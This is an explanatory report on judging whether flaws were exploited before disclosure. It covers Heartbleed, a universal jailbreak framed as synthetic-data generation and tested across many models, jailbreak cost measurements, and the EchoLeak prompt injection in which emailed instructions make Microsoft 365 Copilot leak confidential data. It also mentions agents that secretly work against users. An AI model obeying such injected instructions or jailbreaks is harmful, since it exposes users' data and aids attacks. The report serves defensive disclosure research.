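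## Heartbleed: a search of old network traffic that found nothing

Symantec's file search could not detect attacks that involve no program file. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, allowed such attacks. Many websites use OpenSSL to encrypt their traffic with visitors. The flaw became public on April 7, 2014, after two years in circulation, and researchers then searched old recordings of internet traffic for signs that anyone had exploited it earlier.

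### What the flaw leaked

Heartbleed takes its name from the "heartbeat", a message that one computer sends another to check that their encrypted connection is still open. The sender includes some text and states how long it is, and the receiver sends the same text back. The flawed versions of OpenSSL did not check the stated length. An attacker could send one word, claim it was about 64,000 characters long, and get back the word and whatever lay next to it in the other computer's memory. Attackers could not choose what came back, but they could repeat the request as often as they liked.

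That memory could contain passwords, private messages and the secret key a website uses to prove its identity. A thief with the key can impersonate the site and may be able to read traffic recorded earlier. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, 2014) estimated that the flaw affected 24% to 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular websites.

The pre-disclosure window lasted 754 days, starting with the first release of the flawed code on March 14, 2012. Neel Mehta, who worked on security at Google, found the flaw on March 21, 2014, and the Finnish security company Codenomicon found it independently 12 days later. Two discoveries so close together made it easy to imagine that someone else had found the flaw earlier and kept quiet.

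Companies that knew of Heartbleed in advance did leave evidence in traffic records. Durumeric and colleagues used a service that records technical details of encrypted connections from seven research and university networks. Its data show that Google turned off heartbeats on its servers at least 12 days before disclosure, and that the network company Akamai did so at least four days before. Traffic records can therefore sometimes reveal who knew of a flaw, though attackers who don't protect their own servers leave no such evidence.

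### What "no evidence of exploitation" means

A web server's log lists the requests that reach the web server program. OpenSSL answers heartbeats itself without passing them to that program, as Tomaschik (2014) explained on a security mailing list, so they don't appear in the log. In *Finding the bleeders*, Wesemann (2014) describes looking for attacks on a community college's server during the roughly 36 hours before the college protected it. He found the server log almost useless and turned to the firewall's records. Codenomicon attacked its own servers and stole keys, passwords and emails without leaving a trace, according to its question-and-answer page, *The Heartbleed Bug* (2014).

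A report of "no evidence of exploitation" therefore meant very little if it was based only on server logs. Threatpost's *Difficulty of Detecting OpenSSL Heartbleed Attacks Adds to Problem* quotes a statement from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, that it had no evidence of a breach but that the attack "leaves no evidence by design". Codenomicon said it did not know whether anyone had abused the flaw.

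A company can use the same words whether it has not looked, has looked where an attack would leave no trace, or has searched good records thoroughly. To tell which, a reader needs to know which records the company searched, which dates they covered, and how likely an attack was to show up in them. The same questions apply when vendors use similar phrases about AI products.

Many site owners seem to have taken the lack of evidence as reassurance. Within a month, 73% of the servers still vulnerable two days after disclosure had the fix, but only 10% of the vulnerable popular sites had replaced their certificates, the digital documents that certify a site's key. Of those that did, 14% kept the same key, which made the replacement pointless. Owners replaced certificates faster after a 2008 flaw that certainly compromised keys. Durumeric and colleagues suspect that the less definite risk from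 Heartbleed led some owners to skip the work. Codenomicon treated its own keys as possibly stolen, in case somebody else had found the flaw first.

### Searching stored traffic

Encryption hides the contents of a heartbeat but not its type or size. In an attack, the reply is longer than the request, so an investigator with a recording of the traffic can spot one without decrypting anything. Durumeric and colleagues adapted a traffic-analysis program, Bro, to look for this mismatch and for heartbeats sent unusually early in a connection. They ran it on recordings from four places:

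| Network | Size | Recordings from before disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory | about 137,000 internet addresses | February–March 2012, February–March 2013, and from January 23, 2014 |
| National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center | about 65,500 addresses | from February 2014 |
| International Computer Science Institute | 512 addresses | first week of April 2014 |
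| A decoy server on Amazon's cloud | one decoy | from November 2013 |

The researchers found no attempt to exploit Heartbleed in any of the recordings up to April 7. The search was possible only because the Berkeley laboratory routinely kept traffic in case it needed to investigate something later.

In the paper's introduction, Durumeric and colleagues report no evidence of exploitation before disclosure. In the section on attacks, they conclude more narrowly that the result is strong evidence that nobody who knew of the flaw scanned widely for vulnerable servers during the recorded periods, and add that such scanning could have happened at other times. Recordings existed for about 31% of the days in the window, if the decoy is counted from the start of November 2013. The Berkeley laboratory, the largest of the four, had recordings for only 20%. Together the three research networks covered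 about one in 20,000 of all possible addresses.

Berkeley also blocks computers that scan its network. Durumeric and colleagues think that, after disclosure, this stopped most scanners before they found a server to attack. It would have done the same to earlier scanners, so the largest set of recordings was probably less likely to contain an early attack than its size suggests.

The first attack in the recordings came 21 hours and 29 minutes after disclosure, from a computer at the University of Latvia that tried 13 machines at Berkeley. By the end of April, the team had counted 5,948 attempts from 692 computers. Even 1% of that rate would have averaged two or three attempts a day. The recordings from early 2014 contain none, which is good evidence against a sustained campaign at even that lower rate.

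Most of the 5,948 attempts were probably harmless, since about two-thirds came from two services that test whether sites are vulnerable. Seven attackers succeeded, against 12 computers. *Study Finds No Evidence of Heartbleed Attacks Before the Bug Was Exposed* (Perlroth, 2014) describes three other decoys, run by the University of Michigan, which attracted 41 groups of scanners. The Michigan researchers could not tell whether the scanners were criminals or colleagues studying the problem.

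These later attacks also give a rough idea of how many of one network's attackers appear in another network's recordings. Of the 201 computers that attacked the decoy on Amazon, only 11 also attacked the International Computer Science Institute, which does not block scanners. An investigator with only the institute's recordings would have missed about 95% of the decoy's attackers.

### Suspicious packets from 2013

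Two days after disclosure, the news site Ars Technica reported two possible cases of earlier attacks. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, looked into both.

A server at the company TeskaLabs logged unusual connection errors from late March 2014. Its founder, Ales Teska, reproduced the log entry with a Heartbleed attack script. But masscan, a harmless tool for surveying the internet, could also produce it, because masscan breaks off connections halfway through. Robert Graham, who wrote masscan, pointed this out in Errata Security's *No, we weren't scanning for hearbleed* (2014), and one of the addresses in the log belonged to Graham's company. Teska removed the claim of an attack and, in TeskaLabs' *SeaCat and OpenSSL Heartbleed Bug* (2014), admitted being unable to tell the two apart in retrospect. If an attack and a harmless scan are equally likely to produce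 a log entry, the entry should not change anyone's estimate of whether an attack happened.

The other case is harder to dismiss. Terrence Koeman found packets from November 2013 in old traffic logs stored on magnetic tape. They contained a heartbeat whose stated length differed from its real length, and the bytes matched those in attack code that circulated after disclosure. The packets came from two addresses that seemed to belong to a network of computers recording internet chat conversations. EFF thought this activity made more sense for an intelligence agency than for ordinary criminals. It suggested that early use of the flaw was starting to look likely, and asked other network operators to search their logs for the same pattern.

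The packets are evidence of an attempted attack, because ordinary software has no reason to send a heartbeat with contradictory lengths. They are weaker evidence that data was stolen, because the logs held only incoming packets, not the server's replies. The finding also depends on one operator's records.

The larger search does not contradict Koeman. Berkeley had no recordings from November 2013, so of the four sources only the decoy could have caught an attack that month, and an attacker interested in chat services had no reason to visit the decoy.

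### The report about the NSA

On April 11, 2014, Bloomberg reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had known of Heartbleed for at least two years and regularly used it to gather intelligence. The NSA, the White House and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence all denied the report the same day, according to The Japan Times' *White House, spy agencies deny NSA exploited Heartbleed bug* (2014). The intelligence office's statement, quoted in Wittes's *NSA Knew About and Exploited Heartbleed—Unless it Didn't* (2014), covered the whole federal government and left no obvious loophole.

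Bloomberg's report and the NSA's denial are both hard to check. Nobody outside Bloomberg can question its sources, and a spy agency has a motive to deny using a flaw. But a flat denial is riskier than a refusal to comment, because a later leak could disprove it. If the NSA had known for two years by April 11, 2014, as Bloomberg reported, it must also have found the flaw within four weeks of its release. That would have been fast, but it is possible because the code had been in OpenSSL's public files since the end of 2011.

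The US government sometimes keeps flaws secret. Michael Daniel, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, repeated the denial two weeks later and listed the questions officials should ask before withholding a flaw (full list in Daniel 2014, *Heartbleed*). One was how likely the government would be to know if somebody else were exploiting it. This is a question about detection power, and for Heartbleed the government was not very likely to know.

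The traffic search provides almost no evidence for or against Bloomberg's report, because an agency collecting intelligence from chosen targets would have no reason to attack a physics laboratory in California or an anonymous decoy.

### How far an empty search should lower an estimate

After a search finds nothing, an investigator can calculate how much to lower the estimated probability of prior exploitation. The calculation needs the probability estimated before the search, *p*, and the search's detection power, *d*.

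Suppose attackers exploited 30 of 100 loopholes like the one under investigation before disclosure, so *p* is 0.3. A search with a detection power of 0.5 finds evidence of exploitation for 15 of those 30 and misses the other 15. It also finds nothing for the 70 that nobody exploited. The search therefore finds nothing for 85 loopholes, 15 of which attackers had exploited, so the probability of prior exploitation after an empty result is 15/85, or about 18%.

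The same reasoning works for any numbers. The search misses real exploitation with probability *p*(1 − *d*), and the total probability of an empty result is *p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*), which simplifies to 1 − *pd*. Dividing one by the other gives:

probability of prior exploitation after finding nothing = *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

With a detection power of 0.1, the estimate falls only from 30% to about 28%.

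| Detection power | Starting from 30% | Starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 80% |
| 10% | 28% | 78% |
| 16% (Symantec's file search) | 26% | 77% |
| 50% | 18% | 67% |
| 90% | 4% | 29% |
| 99% | 0.4% | 4% |

A search with low detection power hardly changes the estimate, however many records it covers. If the starting estimate is high, even a good search leaves considerable doubt. The formula assumes the search raises no false alarms, so investigators have to check each apparent hit before relying on it, as the TeskaLabs case shows.

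The Heartbleed search was much better at detecting some attacks than others, so a single figure for its detection power would be misleading. Suppose somebody scanned the whole internet for vulnerable servers on five random days in the window. With recordings for 31% of the days, there is about an 84% chance that at least one scan would appear, if nothing blocked the scans. An attack on a few chosen victims would have almost no chance of appearing.

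Suppose also, with invented figures, that before the search there was a 10% chance of scanning like this and a 20% chance of targeted attacks only. If the search finds nothing, the chance of scanning falls to about 2%, while the chance of targeted attacks rises slightly, to about 22%. The total chance of exploitation falls only from 30% to 24%, because the empty result is strong evidence against scanning but not against targeted attacks, which are more worrying.

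### The rule of three

Sometimes an investigator can check only a sample of the records. A provider investigating a jailbreak might have staff read the conversations of 3,000 randomly chosen accounts and find no misuse. By the statistical rule of three, if a random sample of *n* items contains no cases, the true rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence.

The 3 comes from finding the highest misuse rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no misuse in the sample. If a fraction *q* of accounts misuse the jailbreak, the chance that none of the *n* sampled accounts do is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For small *q*, this is close to *e* raised to the power −*nq*, which equals 5% when *nq* is about 3.

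For a sample of 3,000 accounts, the limit is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If the provider has 10 million accounts, up to 10,000 of them could be misusing the jailbreak, and finding none in the sample would still be unsurprising. The true number could be zero. The rule also assumes that the staff recognize misuse whenever they read it. If they recognize it only half the time, the limit doubles to 20,000.

Larger samples lower the upper limit on the number of misusers, but slowly. To be 95% sure of including at least one misuser, the provider would have to read about 295,000 accounts if there were 100 misusers, and about 2.6 million if there were ten.

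### Why a targeted attack escapes a random sample

Some of the most serious attacks involve very few victims. Starting on April 8, 2014, the day after disclosure, an attacker used Heartbleed against one organization's remote login system for staff. The attacker got past the organization's extra login checks by stealing the codes that identify users who have already logged in. *Attackers Exploit the Heartbleed OpenSSL Vulnerability to Circumvent Multi-factor Authentication on VPNs* (Glyer and DiGiamo, 2014) describes how the security company Mandiant reconstructed the attack.

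The attack was very noticeable on the victim's network. Each request returns at most 64 kilobytes from an unpredictable place in memory, so the attacker had to send many requests, and the organization's intrusion detector raised more than 17,000 alerts. The login records also showed users' connections switching between two distant addresses, sometimes within a second or two. But the attack would have left no sign on any other network, so an investigator who sampled other organizations at random would have missed it.

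A month earlier, the same attack would have triggered no alerts, because nobody had yet written a rule to detect Heartbleed. But the login records would still have shown the addresses switching, so Glyer and DiGiamo advised organizations to search their old records for that pattern. This check detects a consequence of the theft, so it works even if nobody recorded the theft itself.

Random sampling is unlikely to catch a handful of jailbreak users for the same reason. If ten of a provider's 10 million accounts are misusing a jailbreak, a random sample of 3,000 has about a 0.3% chance of including any of them. By the formula, finding no misuse in that sample lowers a starting estimate of 30% only to 29.9%.

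The provider would do better to look where misuse is more likely. Suppose, again with invented figures, that eight of the ten misusers are among 20,000 accounts that had many requests refused shortly before the jailbreak began to work for them. A random sample of 3,000 of those accounts has about a 73% chance of including at least one misuser. But finding none would not put an upper limit on misuse in the other 9.98 million accounts, which would include anyone who arrived with a working jailbreak and never had a request refused.

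## One jailbreak found twice: how likely an earlier finder is

When records don't show whether anyone used a jailbreak before its disclosure, an investigator can still estimate how likely it is that someone else had already found it. Google and Codenomicon discovered Heartbleed 12 days apart, and researchers have measured how often software flaws are rediscovered in this way. At least one universal jailbreak also seems to have had two finders.

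### A by-product of safety research

In the summer of 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper was developing monitors for AI agents at MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers. The monitors had to recognize agents that secretly work against their users. Training the monitors required many realistic records of this behavior, so Barton-Cooper built a system in which AI models wrote them.

On September 9, Barton-Cooper wondered whether a criminal could misuse the system's main prompt, and pasted it into an ordinary chat window. After two or three hours of small changes, the prompt worked reliably as a universal jailbreak on one model. It took roughly three days to confirm that the same prompt, unchanged, worked on three of the four leading models of the time.

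Barton-Cooper then searched the literature and found that other researchers had already published every idea in the prompt, though the combination was new. A little later, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny posted a similar prompt that worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Both prompts present the harmful request as part of producing artificial data. According to Barton-Cooper, the two developed them independently.

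The prompts are similar but not identical, so whether they count as one jailbreak found twice depends on how broadly an investigator defines the technique. A broad definition is more useful for estimating prior exploitation, because someone who misused Pliny's version would have been exploiting much the same weakness.

Barton-Cooper later tested the prompt on 23 models from seven developers, using 179 requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive or computer attacks. Each model received every request twice, once on its own and once inside the jailbreak. Where possible, Barton-Cooper ran the test both with and without the model's step-by-step reasoning. Another AI model graded the answers, and only those with the highest possible score for being specific and convincing counted as successes.

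Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, answered every jailbroken request, and the DeepSeek models and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick answered nearly all of them. Models usually answered fewer when they used reasoning. Kimi K2.5, from Moonshot AI, answered 99.4% of the requests without reasoning and 23.5% with it. Anthropic's newer models answered none, although Claude Opus 4.6 answered 15 of the requests when they came without the jailbreak, usually describing the information as public knowledge.

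These tests took place months after the discovery, so they are weak evidence of what an earlier finder could have done. The September 2025 result, three out of four leading models, is the relevant one.

Barton-Cooper also removed the prompt's six components one at a time, on some of the models. One component was unnecessary. The other five each mattered to at least one model, but few mattered to all. Without the most important one, the jailbreak almost stopped working on several models but still succeeded 47% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro. An earlier finder could therefore have succeeded with only some of the components, and a retrospective search for all six together would miss that person.

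### Why a reported jailbreak can stay secret for months

Barton-Cooper began privately reporting the jailbreak in September 2025 to developers that offered a way to do so. xAI, which makes the Grok models and is now called SpaceXAI, told researchers to email a safety address. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that an October 2025 report to that address, with redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, received only an automatic reply.

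In the autumn of 2025, Grok 4 was one of the easiest models to jailbreak with this prompt. Newer Grok models resisted it almost entirely. xAI may have acted on the report, or its safeguards may have improved for other reasons. Without a reply from xAI, neither the finder nor an outside investigator can tell when or why Grok became resistant.

More than ten months after finding the jailbreak, Barton-Cooper published an account of it that left out the prompt. Several obstacles can delay disclosure this long.

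Many developers offer no suitable channel for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI all exclude them from their programs for reporting security flaws. Google has argued that such problems need long-term work across several fields, and it relies instead on the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons, but found no way to describe an attack method and received no acknowledgment of their report.

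Some developers do offer a program, but the confidentiality agreements at OpenAI and Anthropic do not clearly allow a tester to warn other companies. A jailbreak often works on several companies' models, so the first company may fix its model while the others remain exposed. Some jailbreakers refuse to sign these agreements and post their findings on X instead, which ends the pre-disclosure window and gives everyone the technique before any company has fixed it.

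Fear of legal liability affects both researchers and companies. Researchers who probe a model for harmful answers usually break its terms of use, and the legal protections that companies offer to security researchers may not cover jailbreaks. A company's written record of a danger could later help someone suing it prove negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that this gives developers a reason not to acknowledge reports, although they have no direct evidence that any particular developer stayed silent for this reason. Both have an interest in the matter, Barton-Cooper as someone frustrated by the reporting process and Gleave as the head of FAR.AI, which tests models for developers.

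Anthropic has since opened a less restrictive channel for jailbreaks that get help with cyberattacks from Claude Fable 5. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish the finding once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. The channel pays no reward and does not cover chemical or biological weapons.

### How often two people find the same software flaw

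The longer a loophole stays open, the more time others have to find it. Two studies from 2017 measured how quickly others find the same software flaw, and their results differ widely.

Ablon and Bogart's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (RAND Corporation, 2017) examined 207 exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw, which a private group of hackers had collected between 2002 and 2016. If the owner of the collection checked it once a year and threw out every exploit whose flaw someone else had found and made public, the median loss would be 5.76% a year. With checks every 90 days, the median loss would be 0.87% per check. Over the whole 14 years, outsiders found and published about 40% of the flaws.

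Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, collected 2,679 serious flaws that people had reported in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL. At least two separate parties had reported 340 of them, or 12.7%. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. OpenSSL had only two duplicates among 57 flaws, but its records were incomplete. For example, they list Google as the finder of Heartbleed and omit Codenomicon, which also found it.

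| Share found again | RAND's private collection | Chrome | Android |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within three months | 0.87% | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Within a year | 5.76% | 10.2% | 21.9% |

Much of the gap comes from the kinds of flaws studied. The private group wanted flaws that would be useful in attacks and would stay secret. Ablon and Bogart suggest that such groups look in different places and use different methods from people who report flaws publicly. Chrome and Android attract many searchers, partly because Google pays for reports. *Taking Stock* also includes flaws that are easy to find but hard to exploit.

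RAND's 5.76% is also lower because it is a share of a collection that included exploits whose status was unknown. For the 127 exploits with clearer records, Ablon and Bogart estimated an average life of 6.9 years before an outsider published the flaw, assuming a constant risk of discovery. That is about 13.5% a year, close to the overall rate in *Taking Stock*. The two studies' rates for the first three months still differ greatly.

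Both studies miss people who find a flaw and keep quiet, as criminals and spies usually do. RAND counted a rediscovery only if the flaw became public, and Herr and colleagues counted one only if the second finder told the software maker before the fix.

If a researcher's report is the first a company has received, any earlier finder must have kept quiet. Suppose 10% of flaws receive a second report within three months of the first, and there are as many quiet finders as people who report. If both groups find flaws at a steady rate, about 10% of flaws also had a quiet finder in the three months before the first report. If there is only one quiet finder for every five people who report, the figure is about 2%. Neither study measured the ratio of quiet finders to people who report.

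Barton-Cooper's jailbreak took hours to find and used published ideas, so the higher rediscovery rates in *Taking Stock* are the better comparison. The RAND rates may suit a jailbreak that a specialist team took months to develop.

### Rescorla's case for silence, and Ozment's reply

The rediscovery rate is central to an old argument about whether researchers should disclose flaws. In 2004, Rescorla argued in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* that disclosure can do more harm than good. Many people install patches late or never, so publishing a flaw along with its patch leads to attacks on them. If the researcher says nothing, these attacks happen only if somebody else finds the flaw.

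Rescorla compared the costs. Call the cost of attacks after publication the public cost, and the cost of secret attacks before publication the private cost. Disclosure brings the public cost for certain. Silence brings both costs, but only if a criminal rediscovers the flaw, which happens with probability *p*. Disclosure is therefore better only if:

*p* × (private cost + public cost) > public cost

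If the public cost is 100 and the private cost is 25, both invented figures, *p* would have to exceed 80% to justify disclosure. The formula assumes that every rediscoverer is a criminal. This favors disclosure, because a second honest researcher would do no secret damage.

Rescorla then looked for evidence that finding flaws uses up the supply. If it did, people should find fewer new flaws in a program as it ages, but a public database of flaws showed little sign of this. Two people are unlikely to find the same flaw in a program with a practically endless supply of them. Rescorla concluded that, without evidence of earlier discovery, researchers should behave as if they were the first to find a flaw.

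Ozment, in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, replied in 2005 with evidence from Microsoft's security bulletins, which name the people who reported each flaw. From 2002 to 2004, the bulletins credited somebody for 182 flaws, and at least two people had independently reported 14 of these (7.69%). Ozment checked this by reading the finders' published reports and emailing them. The true rate was probably higher, because Microsoft may not have credited every finder and nobody had a reason to report a flaw after the patch came out.

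Microsoft took between 43 and 758 days to publish patches for these 14 flaws. The second report arrived about 15 months after the first in one case and about two years after in another. CERT/CC, a US center that passes reports to software makers, gave the makers 45 days before it published a flaw, though it allowed extensions. Barton-Cooper's jailbreak remained unpublished for about seven times as long as the 45-day limit.

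Ozment showed that rediscovery is too common to ignore, but at the 7.69% rate he found, Rescorla's formula justifies disclosure only if the private cost is at least 12 times the public cost. Rediscovery becomes more likely over a longer period, which strengthens the case for disclosure. At the 40% that RAND found over 14 years, the private cost would need to be only 1.5 times the public cost.

The formula gives a different answer for a jailbreak of a model that runs on its developer's own computers. Once the developer fixes the model, nobody is left using the vulnerable version, so disclosure may do the public almost no harm. Even a small chance of rediscovery then justifies reporting the jailbreak to the developer. This does not apply to downloaded copies of open-weight models, or to other companies' models that have the same weakness.

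Rescorla's advice to behave as the first discoverer is also hard to apply to an easy jailbreak, because it depends on rediscovery being rare. Ozment listed several reasons why people find the same flaws, and most apply to jailbreaks:

- They use similar tools.
- Only a small part of the product matters for security, so everyone searches there.
- Somebody publishes a new kind of flaw, and others look for more examples of it.
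- A product has just come out, and its most obvious flaws are still there.

The rates in these studies are from before people used AI to search for flaws, so they may be too low for 2026. If thousands of people ask the same few models to look for flaws in the same program, many will probably find the same ones. AI could also find obscure flaws that nobody else would have noticed, which would lower the rate for those flaws.

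### How hard it is to find a jailbreak today

The chance that someone found a jailbreak earlier depends on how much work it takes to find, which Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks calls discoverability. FAR.AI tried to measure that work in July 2026. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, its researchers divided known jailbreaks into building blocks, wrote software to recombine them, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as cyberattacks.

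An attacker with this software would have needed about $58 to find a jailbreak that worked on Grok 4.5 in every domain, and $24 to find one for cyberattacks alone. The software did not break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak for them this way would probably cost more than $14,000. Some of the building blocks came from public forums and code repositories, where a person could find them in about 15 minutes.

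The prices exclude the work of writing the software, so they understate the cost to someone starting from nothing. But they assume an attacker who makes little effort to learn from results. On some models, expert attackers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its own specialists take to jailbreak a model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies compares two models released six months apart. The testers broke the earlier one in about ten minutes with an attack that was already public, while the later one took them more than seven hours. By the time of the talk, they had broken every model they had tested. The institute's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 came after the talk.

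Safeguards also vary within a single model. In one case, the testers needed about five hours to get help with biological weapons but only about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Davies attributes the difference to developers' investment in protecting a few dangerous subjects. An estimate of prior exploitation should therefore be specific to a model and a kind of harm. On the same model, hundreds of people may have found a fraud jailbreak before it was reported, while a biological weapons jailbreak may have had no earlier finder.

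The time needed to find a jailbreak also depends on who is looking. The institute's testers, who took seven hours, look for jailbreaks every day and have two years of earlier attacks to build on. A hobbyist might need weeks or never succeed, but a few well-funded criminal groups or intelligence services could probably match the institute's time.

### Estimating the chance of an earlier finder

An investigator can estimate the chance of an earlier finder by combining a guess about how hard the jailbreak was to find with a guess about how many people were looking. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 teams searched for jailbreaks in a model before a researcher reported one, and that each had a 2% chance of finding that particular technique. Each team then had a 98% chance of missing it, and the chance that all 50 missed it is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36%. The chance that at least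 one team found it is therefore about 64%.

If one finder in ten would misuse the technique, each team has a 0.2% chance of both finding and misusing it. The same calculation gives a 9.5% chance that at least one of the 50 teams misused it. Multiplying 64% by one in ten gives only 6.4%, because that leaves out the chance that several teams found the technique.

| Each team's chance of finding it | Chance that at least one found it | Chance that at least one misused it |
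|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 9.5% | 1% |
| 2% | 64% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 99.5% | 39% |

The result depends heavily on the value in the first column, which nobody can observe directly. The times and prices from the AI Security Institute and FAR.AI can help choose a row. A jailbreak that took a few hours, on a model that costs $58 to break, probably belongs near the bottom of the table. The number of teams is also uncertain but easier to guess. Doubling it to 100 raises the chance of misuse in the middle row from 9.5% to 18%.

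### When finders share their sources

The calculation assumes that the teams are independent, meaning one team's success doesn't make another's more or less likely. In practice, jailbreakers read the same papers and forum posts. Herr and colleagues describe the same problem in software. When well-known researchers repeatedly publish flaws in one product, others search there too, so their discoveries are not independent.

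An extreme example shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that somebody has published the ideas needed for a technique. Each of the 50 teams has a 20% chance of putting the ideas together if they have been published, and no chance otherwise. Each team's overall chance of finding the technique is still 2%.

Before any report arrives, the chance that at least one team has found the technique is only about 10%, because teams can find it only if the ideas behind it are public. Treating the teams' chances as independent would give 64%. A researcher's report proves that the ideas are public, so each of the 50 other teams had a 20% chance of finding the technique, and at least one of them almost certainly did. If one finder in ten would misuse it, the chance of prior exploitation is now about 64%, compared with 9.5% if the teams' chances were treated as independent.

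Real cases are less clear-cut, since a team can also invent an idea that nobody has published. Still, when people draw on a shared source, one person finding a technique is evidence that others could have found it too, and the evidence is stronger when the source is widely available. Barton-Cooper was not looking for a jailbreak and used only ideas that were already public. Both facts suggest that an earlier finder was more likely than the simple calculation implies.

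Published ideas also help an investigator estimate when someone could have discovered the jailbreak. If an essential idea first appeared in a paper in March, most finders who relied on that paper must have discovered the jailbreak later. The investigator could then focus the search of stored conversations on the months after March, although a few people might have had the idea earlier.

### Estimating how many jailbreaks nobody has reported

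Capture-recapture, the fish-counting method that gave a rough total for Symantec's zero-days, can also estimate the number of jailbreaks from two independent lists. Suppose that one group of testers has found 40 jailbreaks for a model and another has found 30, and that six are on both lists. The first group has found six of the second group's 30, or 20%. If it has also found 20% of all the jailbreaks that exist, there are 40 / 0.2, or 200, in total. The general formula is:

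estimated total = (first list × second list) / number on both lists

Together, the two groups have found 64 different jailbreaks, so about 136 would remain unreported. The overlap also gives a rough rediscovery rate. If a criminal group held a random 30 of the 200 jailbreaks, there would be a 15% chance that it already had any particular one a researcher reported.

With such a small overlap, luck has a large effect on the estimate. It would be 400 if the lists had happened to share three jailbreaks instead of six, and 100 if they had shared 12.

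The overlap also depends on what counts as the same jailbreak. Barton-Cooper's prompt and Pliny's would match under a broad definition but not a narrow one. A broader definition increases the overlap and lowers the estimated total, so investigators should settle the definition before they compare the lists.

The estimate is also too low, as it was for Symantec's zero-days, if some jailbreaks are much easier to find than others. Suppose that five of the six shared jailbreaks are so easy that every group finds them. Without those five, the lists contain 35 and 25 jailbreaks and share only one, which gives an estimate of 875 harder ones. An overlap of one is too small for a reliable estimate, but the example shows how a few easy jailbreaks can cause the original estimate to miss a much larger number of harder ones. If the two groups search in different ways, as Ablon and Bogart think private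 and public flaw hunters do, they share too few discoveries and the estimate is too high.

The lists must also cover the same model over the same period. Developers keep changing their safeguards, so a jailbreak that one group found in March may no longer work when the other group starts in June.

FAR.AI found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for each of the two weakest models it tested. When a model has that many, a criminal might well have used a different one from the one reported, so prior exploitation of any particular jailbreak is less likely. But a criminal needs only one, so it is more likely that somebody had already misused the model in some way. An investigator who finds no earlier use of the reported technique has therefore not established that the model was safe before the report.

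Developers can best make these comparisons because they have the reports from their reward programs, the results of their own testers and often those of outside specialists. Testers who have signed confidentiality agreements usually cannot compare lists with one another. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive jailbreak reports for all developers and publish statistics on how many there are, how serious they are and how long companies take to fix them. The clearinghouse could also record how often two people report the same jailbreak and how far apart the reports arrive, which would provide rates for jailbreaks like those in *Taking Stock*.

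## EchoLeak: a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot reported with no known attacks

A company that receives a report of a flaw can search its own records for earlier attacks. Microsoft could do this from January 2025, when security researchers at Aim Labs reported a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Aim Labs named the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed in the CVE catalog as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft published the flaw in June and marked it as not exploited.

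### What an attacker could have stolen

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant for office workers. To answer a question, it looks up relevant emails and files and adds them to the text that its language model reads. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how an outsider could have abused this. The attacker would send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot, worded like ordinary business correspondence. Nothing would happen until the employee asked a question that led Copilot to look up that email. Copilot could then follow the instructions, find confidential details in the other material it had looked up, and send them to the attacker in a web request.

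The employee would not have had to click anything, and the answer would have given no sign of an outsider's influence. But the attacker could not question Copilot directly, so any theft would have depended on what the employee happened to ask. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

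Aim Labs found the flaw, built a working demonstration and told Microsoft, all in January 2025. Microsoft reserved a catalog number on April 9, according to Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), and finished the fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The flaw became public on June 11. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so the fix protected every customer at once, and attackers could not use the flaw in the last weeks before disclosure. Anyone else who knew of the flaw still had at least three months to use it after Aim Labs reported it. They may have had much longer before the report, since more than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024.

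Someone could plausibly have found EchoLeak earlier. The programmer Simon Willison wrote on the day of publication that similar data thefts had already turned up in a dozen products, and he called EchoLeak an extended variant of them (Willison, 2025). Anyone who had followed those cases knew what to look for in Copilot, although EchoLeak also required getting past several of Microsoft's safeguards in turn. Microsoft's acknowledgments name one of its own employees alongside Aim Labs. The employee may have found the flaw independently or only helped investigate it.

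### "Exploited: No"

Microsoft's advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists "Exploited" as "No". The accompanying text reads "This vulnerability has already been fully mitigated by Microsoft". According to the text, users don't need to take any action. The text does not mention a search for earlier attacks.

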